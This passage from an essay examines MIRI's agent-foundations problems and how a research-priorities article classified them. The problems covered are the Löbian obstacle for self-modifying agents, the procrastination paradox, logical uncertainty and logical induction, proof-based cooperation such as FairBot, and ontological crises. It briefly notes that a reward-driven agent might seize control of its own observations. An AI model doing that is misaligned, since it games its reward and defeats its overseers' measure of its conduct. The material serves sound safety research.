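The last case resembles the parent's problem, where every action comes with a proof but the parent can't draw a general conclusion from this. Weaver shows that no consistent theory of this kind can always draw such a conclusion. For any number *g*, a simple calculation settles whether *g* codes a proof of 0 = 1. T can therefore prove that, for every *g*, T proves "*g* does not code a proof of 0 = 1". If T could then prove that no number codes such a proof, it would have proved its own consistency.

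### Successors with weaker theories

A parent can trust a successor that reasons in a weaker theory. Let T₀ be PA, let T₁ be PA plus the claim that PA is sound, let T₂ be T₁ plus the claim that T₁ is sound, and so on. An agent that uses T₃ can complete step 5 for a successor that uses T₂, because the soundness of T₂ is an axiom of T₃. The T₂ agent can approve a T₁ agent, which can approve a T₀ agent. The chain ends after these three upgrades because the series has no theory weaker than PA.

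Starting from T₁₀₀₀ would allow a thousand upgrades, but the designers would still have to choose the number in advance. A more awkward problem is that every successor can prove less than its parent, although successors are supposed to be more intelligent. A successor with faster hardware could find its proofs sooner, but there could still be safe actions that its parent was able to justify and it never could.

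Human mathematicians usually move to stronger theories, while the chain of agents can only move to weaker ones. The "implicit commitment" in Halbach's title is the idea that someone who accepts a theory is also committed to its soundness, which would take a person who accepts PA up to T₁.

### The procrastination paradox

Another option is to keep the theories strong and weaken the trust. One way to do this without contradiction is to use an endless series of theories, each containing the claim that the next is sound. Yudkowsky described in 2013 how this can go wrong.

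An agent has to press a button at some point, and any time will do. At each step it can press or wait. If it waits, its next version faces the same choice, using the next theory in the series. The agent considers waiting first, and waits if it can prove that a press will follow. It reasons that its next version will either press the button or wait, and will wait only if it has proved that a press will follow. The agent trusts the next version's theory, so it concludes that waiting leads to a press in both cases, and it waits. Every later version reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses the button.

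The agent never runs into a contradiction, because the button could always be pressed later, but it has still proved something false. So consistency is too weak a standard for a theory that an agent will act on. *A simple model of the Löbstacle* describes this as a dilemma in which the strongest repairs to self-trust lead to inconsistency and weaker ones can lead to indefinite procrastination.

Fallenstein and Soares thought this result was likely to matter beyond formal logic. It makes intuitive sense without any mention of proofs, and Fallenstein had found the same behaviour in one existing model of reasoning with probabilities. A forum discussion, *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, treats it as a problem of infinite buck-passing and suggests discounting as a way out. Suppose a press is worth 1 now, 0.9 at the next step, 0.81 at the one after, and so on. A press after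 a long delay is then worth little more than never pressing. Without discounting, a press is still worth 1 after a billion steps, so the agent loses nothing by delaying one more step, even though never pressing is worth 0.

It isn't obvious that people would want an agent to discount the future like this. The discussion includes the question of whether a wonderful civilisation that died out after some finite number of steps could be almost as good as one that lasted indefinitely. An agent that discounts the future is committed to the view that it could.

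### Two partial solutions

Fallenstein's "parametric polymorphism" uses the fact that parent and successor act at different times. It adds to PA a symbol κ (kappa), which stands for an unspecified whole number. It also adds a limited form of self-trust: if κ is greater than 0 and the theory proves a statement about κ, then the same statement is true of κ − 1.

Every agent in the chain uses this one theory. At time *t*, an agent may act only if it proves that its action leads to no disaster from *t* up to *t* + κ. Suppose that a parent at time *t* is considering building a successor, and that building it causes no disaster in itself. If κ is 0, the parent has nothing more to prove. If κ is greater than 0, the parent knows that the successor, starting at *t* + 1, will act only if it proves there will be no disaster up to *t* + 1 + κ. The parent may believe what the successor proves with κ −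 1 in place of κ, which gives no disaster up to *t* + κ, as the parent had to prove.

The theory is consistent because all its theorems hold whatever whole number κ is. If κ is 0, the added rule never applies. If κ is 1, the rule relies only on what holds at 0, and so on upwards. In effect this is the descending chain again, with a single theory taking the place of every theory in it.

The method doesn't let the procrastinating agent justify waiting. The agent would have to prove that a press will come within κ steps, and it can't, because κ might be 0. But for the same reason, an agent with a good reason to leave a task to its successor can't justify doing so either. The method suits goals of the form "nothing bad happens" much better than goals of the form "this gets done eventually". Fallenstein and Soares presented a related technique, model polymorphism, at a conference on artificial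 general intelligence in 2014.

Weaver's own proposal replaces provability with "assertibility", the property a sentence has when there is a perfect rational justification for it. He adds a symbol for "is assertible" to arithmetic, along with axioms governing it. Under his axioms, if A is true then A is assertible, and if each of A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on is assertible, then so is "A(*n*) for every *n*". He leaves out the principle that whatever is assertible is true, and drops the classical law that every sentence is either true or false.

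The resulting system proves that all its own theorems are assertible. That is enough for both of the harder cases if the machine may act on sentences it has shown to be assertible. From "A or □A" it can conclude in either case that A is assertible. From a proof that T proves every A(*n*), where T is now the enlarged system, it can conclude that the general statement is assertible. Weaver also proves that if the arithmetic he started from is sound, the system never shows a false sentence of ordinary arithmetic to be assertible, so the machine wouldn't act on one. The machine still can't prove in general that assertible sentences are true, so Löb's theorem continues to apply, and the designers need their own reasons for accepting assertibility as good enough.

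*Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* reports that, by the end of a summer workshop at MIRI, the existing solutions solved both of the standard example problems, the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox. The solutions were still "by no means satisfactory", but because they solved both examples, it was harder to say exactly what was wrong with them.

### Who does the verifying

The case for treating this as a verification problem is fairly strong. The parent is trying to prove an ordinary verification theorem about its successor. Russell and colleagues describe the obstacle as a limit on formal methods: a powerful formal system can't use them "in the obvious way" to gain assurance about systems like itself. They cite Weaver alongside MIRI and leave open whether other verification methods of similar strength would have similar problems.

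Working verification tools also turned out to be useful. In *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (2015), Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar used HOL4, a program that checks proofs in higher-order logic, to derive the principle that Löb's theorem makes so hard to get, "if A is provable, then A". They constructed a model of the logic inside the logic and showed that sentences mean the same inside the model as outside. The construction assumes that an extremely large infinite set exists, which HOL can't prove. With that assumption the logic is one step stronger than the logic whose proofs it accepts, so there's no conflict with Löb's theorem. An infinite series of such assumptions gives model polymorphism. In comments for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that was reviewing MIRI's research, a MIRI researcher says that one of the submitted papers, apparently this one, was chosen mainly for Kumar's theorem-proving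 work.

The main difficulty with treating this as a verification problem is that in ordinary verification, the verifier is separate from the system being verified. The engineers who verified the seL4 kernel had their own reasons to trust their proof checker, and nobody needed the checker to produce a proof of its own soundness. An engineer who wanted a soundness proof could carry it out in a stronger theory.

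An engineer could even get a self-modifying agent past the Löbian obstacle in this way. Suppose the agent's rule allows it to take any action that T proves safe and to build any agent that follows the same rule. The engineer, working in a theory that includes the soundness of T, can prove that neither the first agent nor any later one causes a disaster. The agents themselves don't have to prove anything about T, but they all have to keep the engineer's rule. If one of them finds a better way to judge safety and tries to build a successor that uses it, the engineer's proof doesn't apply, and the agent is back at step 5.

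MIRI was interested in this last situation, which raises a question about how an agent should reason, so it makes sense that MIRI treated the topic as a special case of logical uncertainty. Soares and Fallenstein expected practical agents to eventually use uncertain reasoning, but considered formal logic "a good starting point" for research. In comments for Open Philanthropy, the MIRI researcher also denied that such agents need to resemble theorem provers any more than humans do.

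This leaves MIRI open to the objection that the obstacle comes from the choice of model. People make plans that depend on their future selves without first proving that they are consistent. Soares and Fallenstein replied that many of the same obstacles had carried over into early probabilistic logics. That is some evidence, but those systems were closely related to formal logic, so it would have been more surprising if the obstacles had disappeared. The procrastination paradox seems to be better evidence, because it is easy to recognise the same mistake in people.

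Even a complete solution to the obstacle would leave much that verification doesn't cover. An agent that relies on proofs must still assume a probability distribution over possible environments, as *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* points out, and it must assume that its memory is reliable even to calculate correlations between its actions and observations. If those assumptions are false, the failure is one of validity. FLI's longer text, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, also raises the possibility that good software-engineering standards might prove a better source of confidence in large AI systems than formal proof, or that formal verification might be too expensive for the teams closest to superintelligence when they need it.

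The verification heading therefore fits the Löbian obstacle, the only part of the problem the priorities article describes. It is much less suited to the wider question of how to reason well about a smarter mind, and a reader of the article would hardly know that MIRI was asking that question.

### Later work on self-trust

Since 2015 researchers have mostly tried to change the setting in which the obstacle appears. One approach replaces proof with probability, as in the "logical inductor", an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences. *escaping the loebian obstacle* mentions this work but argues that the obstacle was never a real problem. It proposes giving the agent a belief about its logic that isn't one of the logic's axioms. A commenter objected that the same proofs still seem to work, unless the new belief changes the condition under which the agent acts.

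*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) extends the problem to the logics that philosophers, economists and computer scientists use to model knowledge and belief. Löb's theorem needs only sentences that can refer to themselves and an agent that knows whatever its logic proves, draws the consequences of what it knows, and knows that it knows things. Many standard logics of knowledge meet the three conditions on the agent and add that whatever an agent knows is true. With self-reference allowed, Löb's theorem then makes every sentence provable. Belief can be false, so logics of belief add only that an agent doesn't believe contradictions, but even this weaker assumption makes every sentence provable.

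The paper offers two replacement logics that avoid the problem. It also concludes, correctly, that most existing models of agency are unsuitable for reflective agents. This is less alarming than it sounds, because players in a typical game theory model can't form self-referential sentences, so the inconsistency doesn't arise there.

Work on "tiling" agents, which approve of successors like themselves, also continues. A research note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, considers an agent that may be slightly wrong about which action its future self will find best. It shows that the error passes into the final result without growing. This doesn't guarantee that the agent will leave its own design alone. For that, the error has to shrink to zero as the agent learns, across all the self-modifications it might consider.

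In a comment on *seeking collaborators*, which invites people to join a research programme on tiling, one reader questions how much the Löbian obstacle should matter. The reader thinks this research is important for an AI system that improves itself all the way to superintelligence, but would be more excited about designs in which a "fixed meta level" of the learning algorithm never changes, while the AI system it produces can still become very powerful. Such a design might be easier to prove things about, for much the same reason that the engineer's proof works when every agent has to keep the same rule.

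Russell and colleagues called the verification of self-modifying systems "distinctive to long-term concerns". By July 2026, people designing systems with current language models faced this problem too. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) proposes SEA, a design with a fixed level of this kind. In a self-evolving agent, the policy being updated also produces the data and the evaluator, which undermines most of learning theory's guarantees. SEA keeps its base model frozen and can modify only a small add-on that steers the model and the software around it. Each change must pass a statistical test whose error guarantee holds no matter when the test stops. The tests draw on a fixed budget of allowed error, and every accepted change comes with a certificate that people can audit.

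This is verification in the priorities article's looser sense, which accepts high confidence in place of proof. SEA avoids the Löbian obstacle because its tests don't have to prove their own soundness. However, the agent can improve only so far, because the tests can only select among behaviours that the frozen model already produces.

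## Why were logical uncertainty and decision theory filed under validity?

Russell and colleagues place logical uncertainty under validity, together with decision theory and embedded agents, in their paragraph on the "foundations of reasoning and decision". They give no argument for this, so the case for or against it has to come from the problems themselves. Logical uncertainty affects real machines almost all the time, and a parent agent's reasoning about a smarter successor is an extreme case of it.

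### A known machine with an unknown output

Soares and Fallenstein introduce logical uncertainty with a black box that has one input chute and two output chutes. Inside is a Rube Goldberg machine, a very complicated device that takes a ball and drops it out of one chute or the other. Someone who doesn't know which machine is in the box can't tell where the ball will come out. Probability theory handles this well, because that person can assign a probability to each possible machine and add up the probabilities of the machines that send the ball left.

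Now suppose this person gets the full blueprint. It determines where the ball will go, but the machine is too complicated for them to work out the answer. Probability theory can't represent this uncertainty because it assumes that reasoners are logically omniscient, meaning that they know every consequence of whatever they believe.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives an example of where probability theory fails. Let φ be the statement that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. By the rules of probability, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If φ is true, "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, because a true mathematical statement follows from anything. A reasoner who obeys the rules must then be as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2. If φ is false, the reasoner must be equally sure that it is false. Someone who hasn't calculated the digit should give φ a probability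 of about 10 per cent, but can't do so under these rules. The problem has been known since at least 1950, when the statistician I. J. Good wrote about it.

An agent faces logical uncertainty whenever it works out the consequences of a plan, the effect of running some software or the meaning of an observation. On 9 January 2015, two days before the open letter, MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced the supporting paper on the topic and acknowledged that there was no satisfactory theory of reasoning under logical uncertainty.

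### Probabilities over complete theories

The standard formal answer goes back to a 1964 paper by the logician Haim Gaifman. A complete theory settles every sentence of a formal language as true or false. Arithmetic has many complete theories that are consistent with its usual axioms, since the axioms leave some sentences open. Gaifman's proposal amounts to spreading probability over these theories:

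P(φ) = the total probability of the complete, consistent theories in which φ is true.

Probabilities of this kind are called coherent. Every theorem gets probability 1 and every contradiction gets 0. If two sentences can't both be true, the probability that either is true is the sum of their probabilities.

This doesn't directly help with the black box. The blueprint determines which chute the ball comes out of, so a coherent reasoner must already give each chute a probability of 1 or 0. A bounded reasoner can only approximate coherence. Soares and Fallenstein suggest that it might consider every assignment of "true" and "false" that looks consistent so far, and discard each one when it finds a contradiction. The sentences "the ball comes out on the left" and "the ball comes out on the right" have four possible assignments. The reasoner soon notices that the ball can't come out of both chutes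 or neither, which leaves two. If these have equal weight, each chute gets a probability of one half until the reasoner has traced the machine to the end.

The reasoner also needs starting weights, which Soares and Fallenstein call a logical prior. Marcus Hutter and colleagues defined an attractive logical prior in 2013, but Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved that year that no program can even approximate it.

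The trouble comes from a condition that Gaifman had proposed and Hutter's group wanted to meet. It requires a reasoner's confidence in a general claim to approach certainty as the reasoner sees more instances of the claim. For example, a reasoner that checks 4, 6, 8 and so on should become steadily more confident of Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

Combined with coherence, this requirement is far too strong. Suppose that a general claim is true and that a simple calculation can confirm each instance. Every instance is then a theorem and has probability 1, so the general claim must also have probability 1, whether or not anyone can prove it. The same argument applies to more complicated claims built from these, layer by layer, until every truth of arithmetic has probability 1. A program that approached such an assignment, even with unlimited time,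 would define arithmetical truth within arithmetic, which Alfred Tarski proved impossible in the 1930s.

Anyone who wants a prior that a machine can approximate has to give up some other property they might want. Demski and Paul Christiano had each proposed other priors, but Soares and Fallenstein found neither proposal fully satisfactory. They said part of the difficulty was not knowing which properties to want, or which were possible.

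### The prisoner's dilemma against a copy

Decision theory has a related gap. A deterministic program in a deterministic world will take exactly one of its available actions. To evaluate any other action, it has to suppose that it produces an output it doesn't actually produce.

Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the difficulty with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) quotes a 1988 version in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the usual payoffs are 3 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator.

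| | Right cooperates | Right defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Left cooperates** | 2 each | Left 0, Right 3 |
| **Left defects** | Left 3, Right 0 | 1 each |

Standard causal reasoning holds the other player's choice fixed, because neither player can physically affect the other. Left then gains one point by defecting, whatever Right does (3 instead of 2, or 1 instead of 0). Right reasons the same way, so both defect and get 1.

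Now suppose Right is an exact copy of Left, running the same deterministic program on the same input. They must act alike, so they either both cooperate and get 2 each, or both defect and get 1 each. Cooperation is therefore better. Causal reasoning still recommends defection, even if both players know they are copies, because it compares outcomes that can't occur.

The claim that Left's copy would cooperate if Left did depends on what counts as a copy, which is hard to say. Right might run the same algorithm in another programming language, or might do the same as Left only 98 per cent of the time. At 98 per cent, cooperating has an expected value of 0.98 × 2 + 0.02 × 0 = 1.96 and defecting has one of 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 3 = 1.04. Cooperating is better as long as the probability of a match is above 75 per cent. An agent in the real world would have to work out that probability from what it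 knows about the other program. It would also need a reason to think that the probability still applies to the action it isn't going to take.

MIRI calls a supposition of this kind a logical counterfactual. Ordinary logic can't evaluate one, because anything follows from a contradiction. If Left's program provably defects, then "if Left cooperates, everyone gets a million points" is a valid deduction. People can do better. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a mathematician, asked what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false, might reply that non-modular elliptic curves would exist (the proof of the theorem works by ruling these out). Nobody has a formal account of why this answer is better than "everything".

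Although the example is artificial, Soares and Fallenstein argue that practical agents will have to deal with others who act on imperfect but well-informed predictions of the agents' behavior.

### Cooperation by proof

Barasz and colleagues studied the prisoner's dilemma between programs that can read each other's source code. Game theorists had worked on this since the 1980s and already had a program, which Barasz and colleagues call CliqueBot, that cooperates only if its opponent's code is identical to its own. Two CliqueBots cooperate, and neither would do better by switching to another program. Moshe Tennenholtz named such a pair a "program equilibrium" in 2004. But this cooperation is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy's code makes both programs defect.

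Simulating the opponent seems more flexible, but two programs that simulate each other never finish. Barasz and colleagues used proof instead. Their program, FairBot, searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

When FairBot plays against itself, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem consistent with its rule. Let P be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". From FairBot's code, one can prove that if P is provable, then P is true. P is then provable by Löb's theorem, which also caused the parent agent's trouble with its successor, so each FairBot finds the proof and cooperates. Vladimir Slepnev first proved this result. It depends on FairBot looking for a proof of cooperation. A program that defected only on finding a proof that its opponent defects would, by the same reasoning, defect against itself.

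FairBot is also "unexploitable", meaning that it never cooperates with a program that defects against it, provided its formal system proves only truths. Its one clear fault is cooperating with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everybody, when it could safely defect and get 3 points instead of 2. PrudentBot corrects this by cooperating only if it can also prove that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects.

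| Program | Cooperates if | Its score against a reworded copy of itself | Its score against CooperateBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | the opponent's code is identical to its own | 1 | 3 |
| FairBot | it can prove that the opponent cooperates with it | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | it can also prove that the opponent defects against a constant defector | 2 | 3 |

PrudentBot needs a stronger theory for its second proof than for its first. To show that a FairBot would defect against a program that always defects, it has to rule out a proof in arithmetic that the defector cooperates. This requires assuming that arithmetic is consistent, which arithmetic can't prove about itself. The second proof also has to involve a third program. Barasz and colleagues show that an agent of this type can't tell FairBot from CooperateBot if its proofs concern only its own match, since both provably cooperate with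 it.

Barasz and colleagues defend defecting against CooperateBot, which can seem unkind, by comparing the bot to a cold virus. Someone with a cold is deciding whether to go out and infect people. The virus could "defect" by mutating into something worse, but it won't, and nobody thinks the patient owes it cooperation in return.

They acknowledged limits to the results. No program can do best against every opponent, because for any program, somebody can write an opponent that punishes it. The set-up also requires a perfectly reliable exchange of source code and perhaps impossibly long computations. They answered "no, not yet" to the question of whether intelligent, rational agents will therefore cooperate in one-shot dilemmas.

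These programs also don't provide a theory of logical counterfactuals. FairBot follows a rule its designers chose by comparing the consequences of cooperating and defecting, but it never makes that comparison itself. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a procedure that would find the best action in any setting, including those with no clear line between the agent and its environment. They treated the cooperation results as a promising lead.

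### A predictor outside its world

Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of induction is the usual starting point for a mathematical account of learning about an unknown world. A predictor receives one bit, 0 or 1, at each step and has to predict those that follow. Its hypotheses are all the computer programs that could be producing the bits, and each program starts with a weight that halves for every extra bit of length. After 0101010101, both "repeat 01 for ever" and "repeat 01 five times, then print only zeros" still fit the bits. If the second program is 20 bits longer, its weight is about a million times smaller, so the predictor assigns a high probability to another 01.

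Soares and Fallenstein admired this theory because it specifies which worlds are possible, how likely each is to begin with, and how to score the agent. But it assumes that the agent and its environment are separate except for the channel that carries the bits. A real machine is a physical part of what it predicts. Suppose a computer must forecast the temperature of the small room it stands in. Its processor heats the room, so the correct forecast depends partly on how long the computer takes to make it.

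Solomonoff's predictor can't be one of its own hypotheses. More hardware wouldn't change this, because the hypotheses are all computable programs and the predictor, which has to account for every possible program, isn't computable.

A theory of naturalized induction would have to specify which environments contain a given algorithm, which of those environments are simple, and how to score an agent inside one. Hutter had extended Solomonoff's problem to agents that act as well as predict, with a reward computed from what the agent observes. His version still separates the agent from its environment, and it adds another difficulty, because an agent might score well by seizing control of its own observations. Scoring the state of the world instead leads to the problem of ontology identification.

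The three topics depend on one another. An embedded agent can't compute everything about a world that includes its own computation, so Soares and Fallenstein considered naturalized induction to be inherently a problem of logical uncertainty. They also thought a theory of counterfactuals would first need an account of logical uncertainty.

### What the link to bounded rationality did

The priorities article lists MIRI's three topics after bounded rationality, which in the tradition of Horvitz and Russell is about how a reasoner should use limited time. Suppose a chess program estimates that one more second of search has a 10 per cent chance of finding a move worth 5 points more than its current best, and that using the second loses 1 point. The search gains 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 points on average, which is less than the 1 point lost, so the program should stop searching and move.

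The 10 per cent in this example is a probability about the result of a calculation that the program hasn't done. Bounded rationality therefore needs some treatment of logical uncertainty, which is the best reason for putting the two side by side. The older tradition also adds a useful requirement to MIRI's theory. Besides holding reasonable beliefs about every mathematical sentence, an agent should work on those that affect its decisions and stop when the right decision is clear.

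The link may also help explain why they chose this heading. Under short-term validity, Russell and colleagues had already mentioned an argument by Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen that an ethical standard may take too much computation to apply in an emergency, so designers need approximations that take less. Limited computation was thus already part of what they meant by validity, but it also came up in their short-term verification section. That section calls for research on "anytime" components, which can return an answer whenever they are interrupted, and on "metalevel control", which decides what to compute next.

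The link obscured the fact that these problems are hard for different reasons. With unlimited computing power, the reasoner could trace the Rube Goldberg machine at once and would have no logical uncertainty about it. The same power wouldn't help the player facing its copy, because calculating exactly what it was going to do would make it even harder to say what would happen if it did something else. Solomonoff's predictor is already more powerful than any computer could be, but the world it models still doesn't include the predictor itself. A reader who assumed the other problems were like the first in the list could easily conclude that faster hardware would make them all easier.

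In the same paragraph, Russell and colleagues also cite Tennenholtz and the workshop version of the FairBot paper on correlated behaviour. The FairBot paper came out of a workshop that MIRI hosted in April 2013, so MIRI's part in the paragraph was larger than its three technical reports suggest. For embedded agents, they cite Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring's 2012 paper *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* alongside MIRI's work.

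### Missing specifications

Decision theory is the clearest argument for the validity heading. Engineers could prove that a program always chooses the action with the best causal consequences. In a prisoner's dilemma against its copy, that program would defect and get 1 point, while a program that failed the requirement could cooperate with its own copy and get 2. Soares and Fallenstein thought causal reasoning was powerful enough to support a smarter-than-human system. Such a system might systematically act in undesirable ways even if its goals were good, which is a failure of validity in Russell and colleagues' sense.

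Naturalized induction fits the scheme as a case where an assumption about the environment is false. Solomonoff induction's guarantees hold if the environment is separate from the predictor, but any real machine is part of its environment.

But unlike an agent's designers, the robot vacuum cleaner's designers could correct the requirement, because everyone knew what a clean floor was. The corresponding requirement for an agent would be something like "take the best action available", which nobody can express mathematically without an account of what the other actions would have led to. Validity concerns systems that meet their formal requirements, and no satisfactory formal requirement exists in this case.

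Soares and Fallenstein explain this earlier stage through the history of chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing automaton, couldn't be a pure machine, because each step in a calculation follows necessarily from the last, while no chess move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described ideal chess as a search through a tree of possible moves, working back from the end of the game. Nobody can build the whole tree, but it defines the ideal that a practical chess program approximates. Before Shannon, it would have been hard to justify confidence in any shortcut for playing chess, because nobody had specified the full procedure that the shortcut was meant to replace.

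Soares and Fallenstein admitted that practice has often come before theory in engineering, but argued that theory should come first when mistakes can kill people. Someone who expects to find mistakes in time could reasonably reject that judgement about risk. Soares and Fallenstein's description of the problem would still hold, since the theory they wanted would supply the specifications that verification and validation both need before they can start.

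Logical uncertainty is the worst fit for validity of the three, because it affects engineers as well as how well an agent reasons. When a verifier runs out of time before finding a proof or a counterexample, engineers have no principled way to estimate how likely the theorem is to be true. A good theory of logical uncertainty would be at least as useful for verification as for validity, since high confidence can stand in for proof in verification.

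### Logical induction

The largest result on these problems came in September 2016. Some months earlier, MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* had described two properties that the researchers could achieve separately but not together. One was respecting logical relationships, such as by giving two mutually exclusive claims probabilities that add up to no more than 1. The other was respecting statistical patterns, such as by giving a probability of 10 per cent to "the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π is a 7" without better information.

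Garrabrant and colleagues got both from a single criterion, which they explain in terms of a stock market. Each mathematical sentence has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probabilities are the prices, so a probability of 75 per cent means that the reasoner will buy or sell the share for 75 cents. A slow theorem prover publishes a growing list of proven sentences, and traders buy and sell by fixed strategies. Each day, a trader's holdings have a value under every assignment of truth values that the theorem prover hasn't yet ruled out. A trader "exploits" the market if these values never fall below some fixed loss but rise without limit.

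*The logical induction criterion:* no trader whose strategy can be computed in polynomial time exploits the market.

Polynomial time means that the work needed on day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) briefly states the criterion and gives the theorem that, for any theorem prover, some computable sequence of beliefs satisfies it.

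Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem prover publishes the sentence on day 20, the trader has never had more than $10 at risk. By day 100 it has paid $50 for shares worth $100, and it gains another 50 cents each day. The market is exploitable, so a logical inductor (a reasoner that meets the criterion) can't keep the price at 50 cents. Similarly, if the market kept selling "the *n*th digit of π is a 7" for 5 cents, a trader that bought every time would make about 5 cents a share on average. The price has to approach 10 cents, unless there is a quick way to predict the digits.

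A logical inductor can also assign high probability to true claims before a theorem prover can prove them. For example, a program might always output 0, 1 or 2, although there is no general proof of this and each run takes far longer than the last. Once the logical inductor has learned the pattern, it assigns high probability on day *n* to the claim that the *n*th output is 0, 1 or 2, however many years the run would take. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to how G. H. Hardy learned to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's conjectures before they were proved.

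Sentences that refer to their own prices can create a paradox. For example, a sentence might be true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. If the price is 49 cents, a share is worth a dollar and traders should buy. If it is 50 cents, the share is worth nothing and they should sell. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid the paradox by requiring each trader's orders to change continuously with the price, as if traders couldn't see prices with perfect precision. Between a price at which a trader buys and one at which it sells, there must then be a price at which it does neither. Their algorithm finds such prices for a "supertrader" that combines the strategies of more and more traders each day.

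"Logical Induction" lists seventeen properties that people had wanted in a logically uncertain reasoner. Its algorithm was designed to have only two of them, being computable and hard to exploit, and the paper proves that ten others follow. In the limit, the algorithm's probabilities are coherent in Gaifman's sense. It avoids Sawin and Demski's impossibility result by not meeting Gaifman's other condition, that enough examples should make a reasoner certain of a general claim. In the limit, its beliefs also outperform Solomonoff's predictor, although the algorithm is computable at every step.

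Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It uses its resources inefficiently, and its good properties hold only eventually, with poor guarantees about when, so someone who stops it on a particular day can't be sure that it has learned a particular pattern. Restricting the market to simpler traders would make the algorithm faster but also, in their word, "dumber".

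The algorithm is inefficient and cannot concentrate on questions relevant to a decision. Garrabrant and colleagues connect both limitations with bounded rationality, citing work by Russell and Eric Wefald. They also found it unclear how well the algorithm handles questions about what would follow if something false were true. Their work made great progress on logical uncertainty but almost none on bounded rationality, although the 2015 paragraph had presented the two as closely related.

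### Embedded agents and programs that read programs

In 2018 Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant gave these topics a common explanation in *Embedded Agency*. They contrast Alexei, who plays a video game from outside and can treat it as a separate object, with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to change. Emmy has to make choices without a clean list of what would follow from each, and to model a world bigger than her own mind. Demski and Garrabrant trace these problems to the agent being part of the world, and see limited computation as one result of that.

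A well-known example shows how a logical counterfactual can fail even when the choice is trivial. An agent can take a $5 note or a $10 note, and it decides by looking for proofs about what each choice would lead to. Suppose it finds a proof of "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing". It then takes the $5. The second half of the statement now counts as true, because the agent never takes the $10. So if the statement is provable, it is true, and by Löb's theorem it is provable. The agent therefore takes the smaller note without making a logical error.

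Research on program equilibrium developed more steadily. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* extends the argument to programs with limited proof searches, and Andrew Critch published a resource-bounded version of Löb's theorem in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 2019. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) cites both, along with a 2022 paper on "open-source game theory" by Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell. Russell was also the lead author of the priorities article, which had described the problem in half a sentence.

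The construction was still in use in December 2025, in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, a paper on agents whose behaviour depends on the other agents' policies. An appendix uses the same argument as Slepnev to show that FairBot cooperates with itself, then examines whether either player could gain by switching to another program. Like Barasz and colleagues, it assumes that whatever the formal system proves is true.

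## What became of ontological crises and value learning?

Even an agent that reasons and decides well needs a goal that refers to something in its model of the world. MIRI's agenda includes two problems about such goals, ontology identification (finding what a goal refers to) and value learning (giving a system the right goal). Russell and colleagues kept only value learning as a recognisable problem, though two of their other questions overlap with ontology identification.

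### Souls, heat and diamonds

In this literature, an ontology is the set of basic things that a world model contains. Programmers usually state an agent's goal in terms of its ontology, so if the agent replaces the ontology with a better one, the goal may stop meaning anything. *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* gives the hypothetical example of a well-meaning AI system whose goal is to maximise the number of people whose souls go to heaven. At first it tries to make people more compassionate and increase church attendance. Then it reaches a complete scientific understanding of human beings and finds that souls do not exist.

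Nothing the system can do now makes any difference to its goal. The programmers might say they had really wanted people to be kind, or to die without fear, but these are different goals, and the system has no reason to pick either. The compilers worry that other goals, such as making human life as meaningful as possible, could also turn out to be undefined.

Four years earlier, de Blanc had given an example from physics in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), which he wrote for MIRI under its earlier name. An agent that knows only classical physics has to keep part of a room at a certain temperature, which depends on the movement of atoms. The agent then switches to quantum physics, where atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined, and its new model may not include them at all. People went through the same change in physics and kept using thermostats, so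 there is presumably a sensible way to carry such a goal over to the new physics. De Blanc suggested finding out how people do it.

In MIRI's own example, Soares and Fallenstein imagine scoring a system by how much diamond its environment contains after it has acted. The amount of diamond is usually defined as the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. Arbital's reference page *Ontology identification problem* explains that such a precise definition avoids the difficulty of conveying complex values to an agent. The page also assumes that the agent has unlimited computing power, a processor outside the world it acts on, and no other agents like itself to deal with. These assumptions remove most of MIRI's other research problems, but the programmers still may not know what the universe is ultimately made of.

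*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) describes a possible failure in which programmers look at a system's first world model, which consists of atoms, and write a tool that finds the carbon atoms in it. The system later develops a nuclear model, whose basic objects are protons, neutrons and electrons. The tool finds no carbon atoms in the new model, so the system evaluates every outcome as containing zero diamond.

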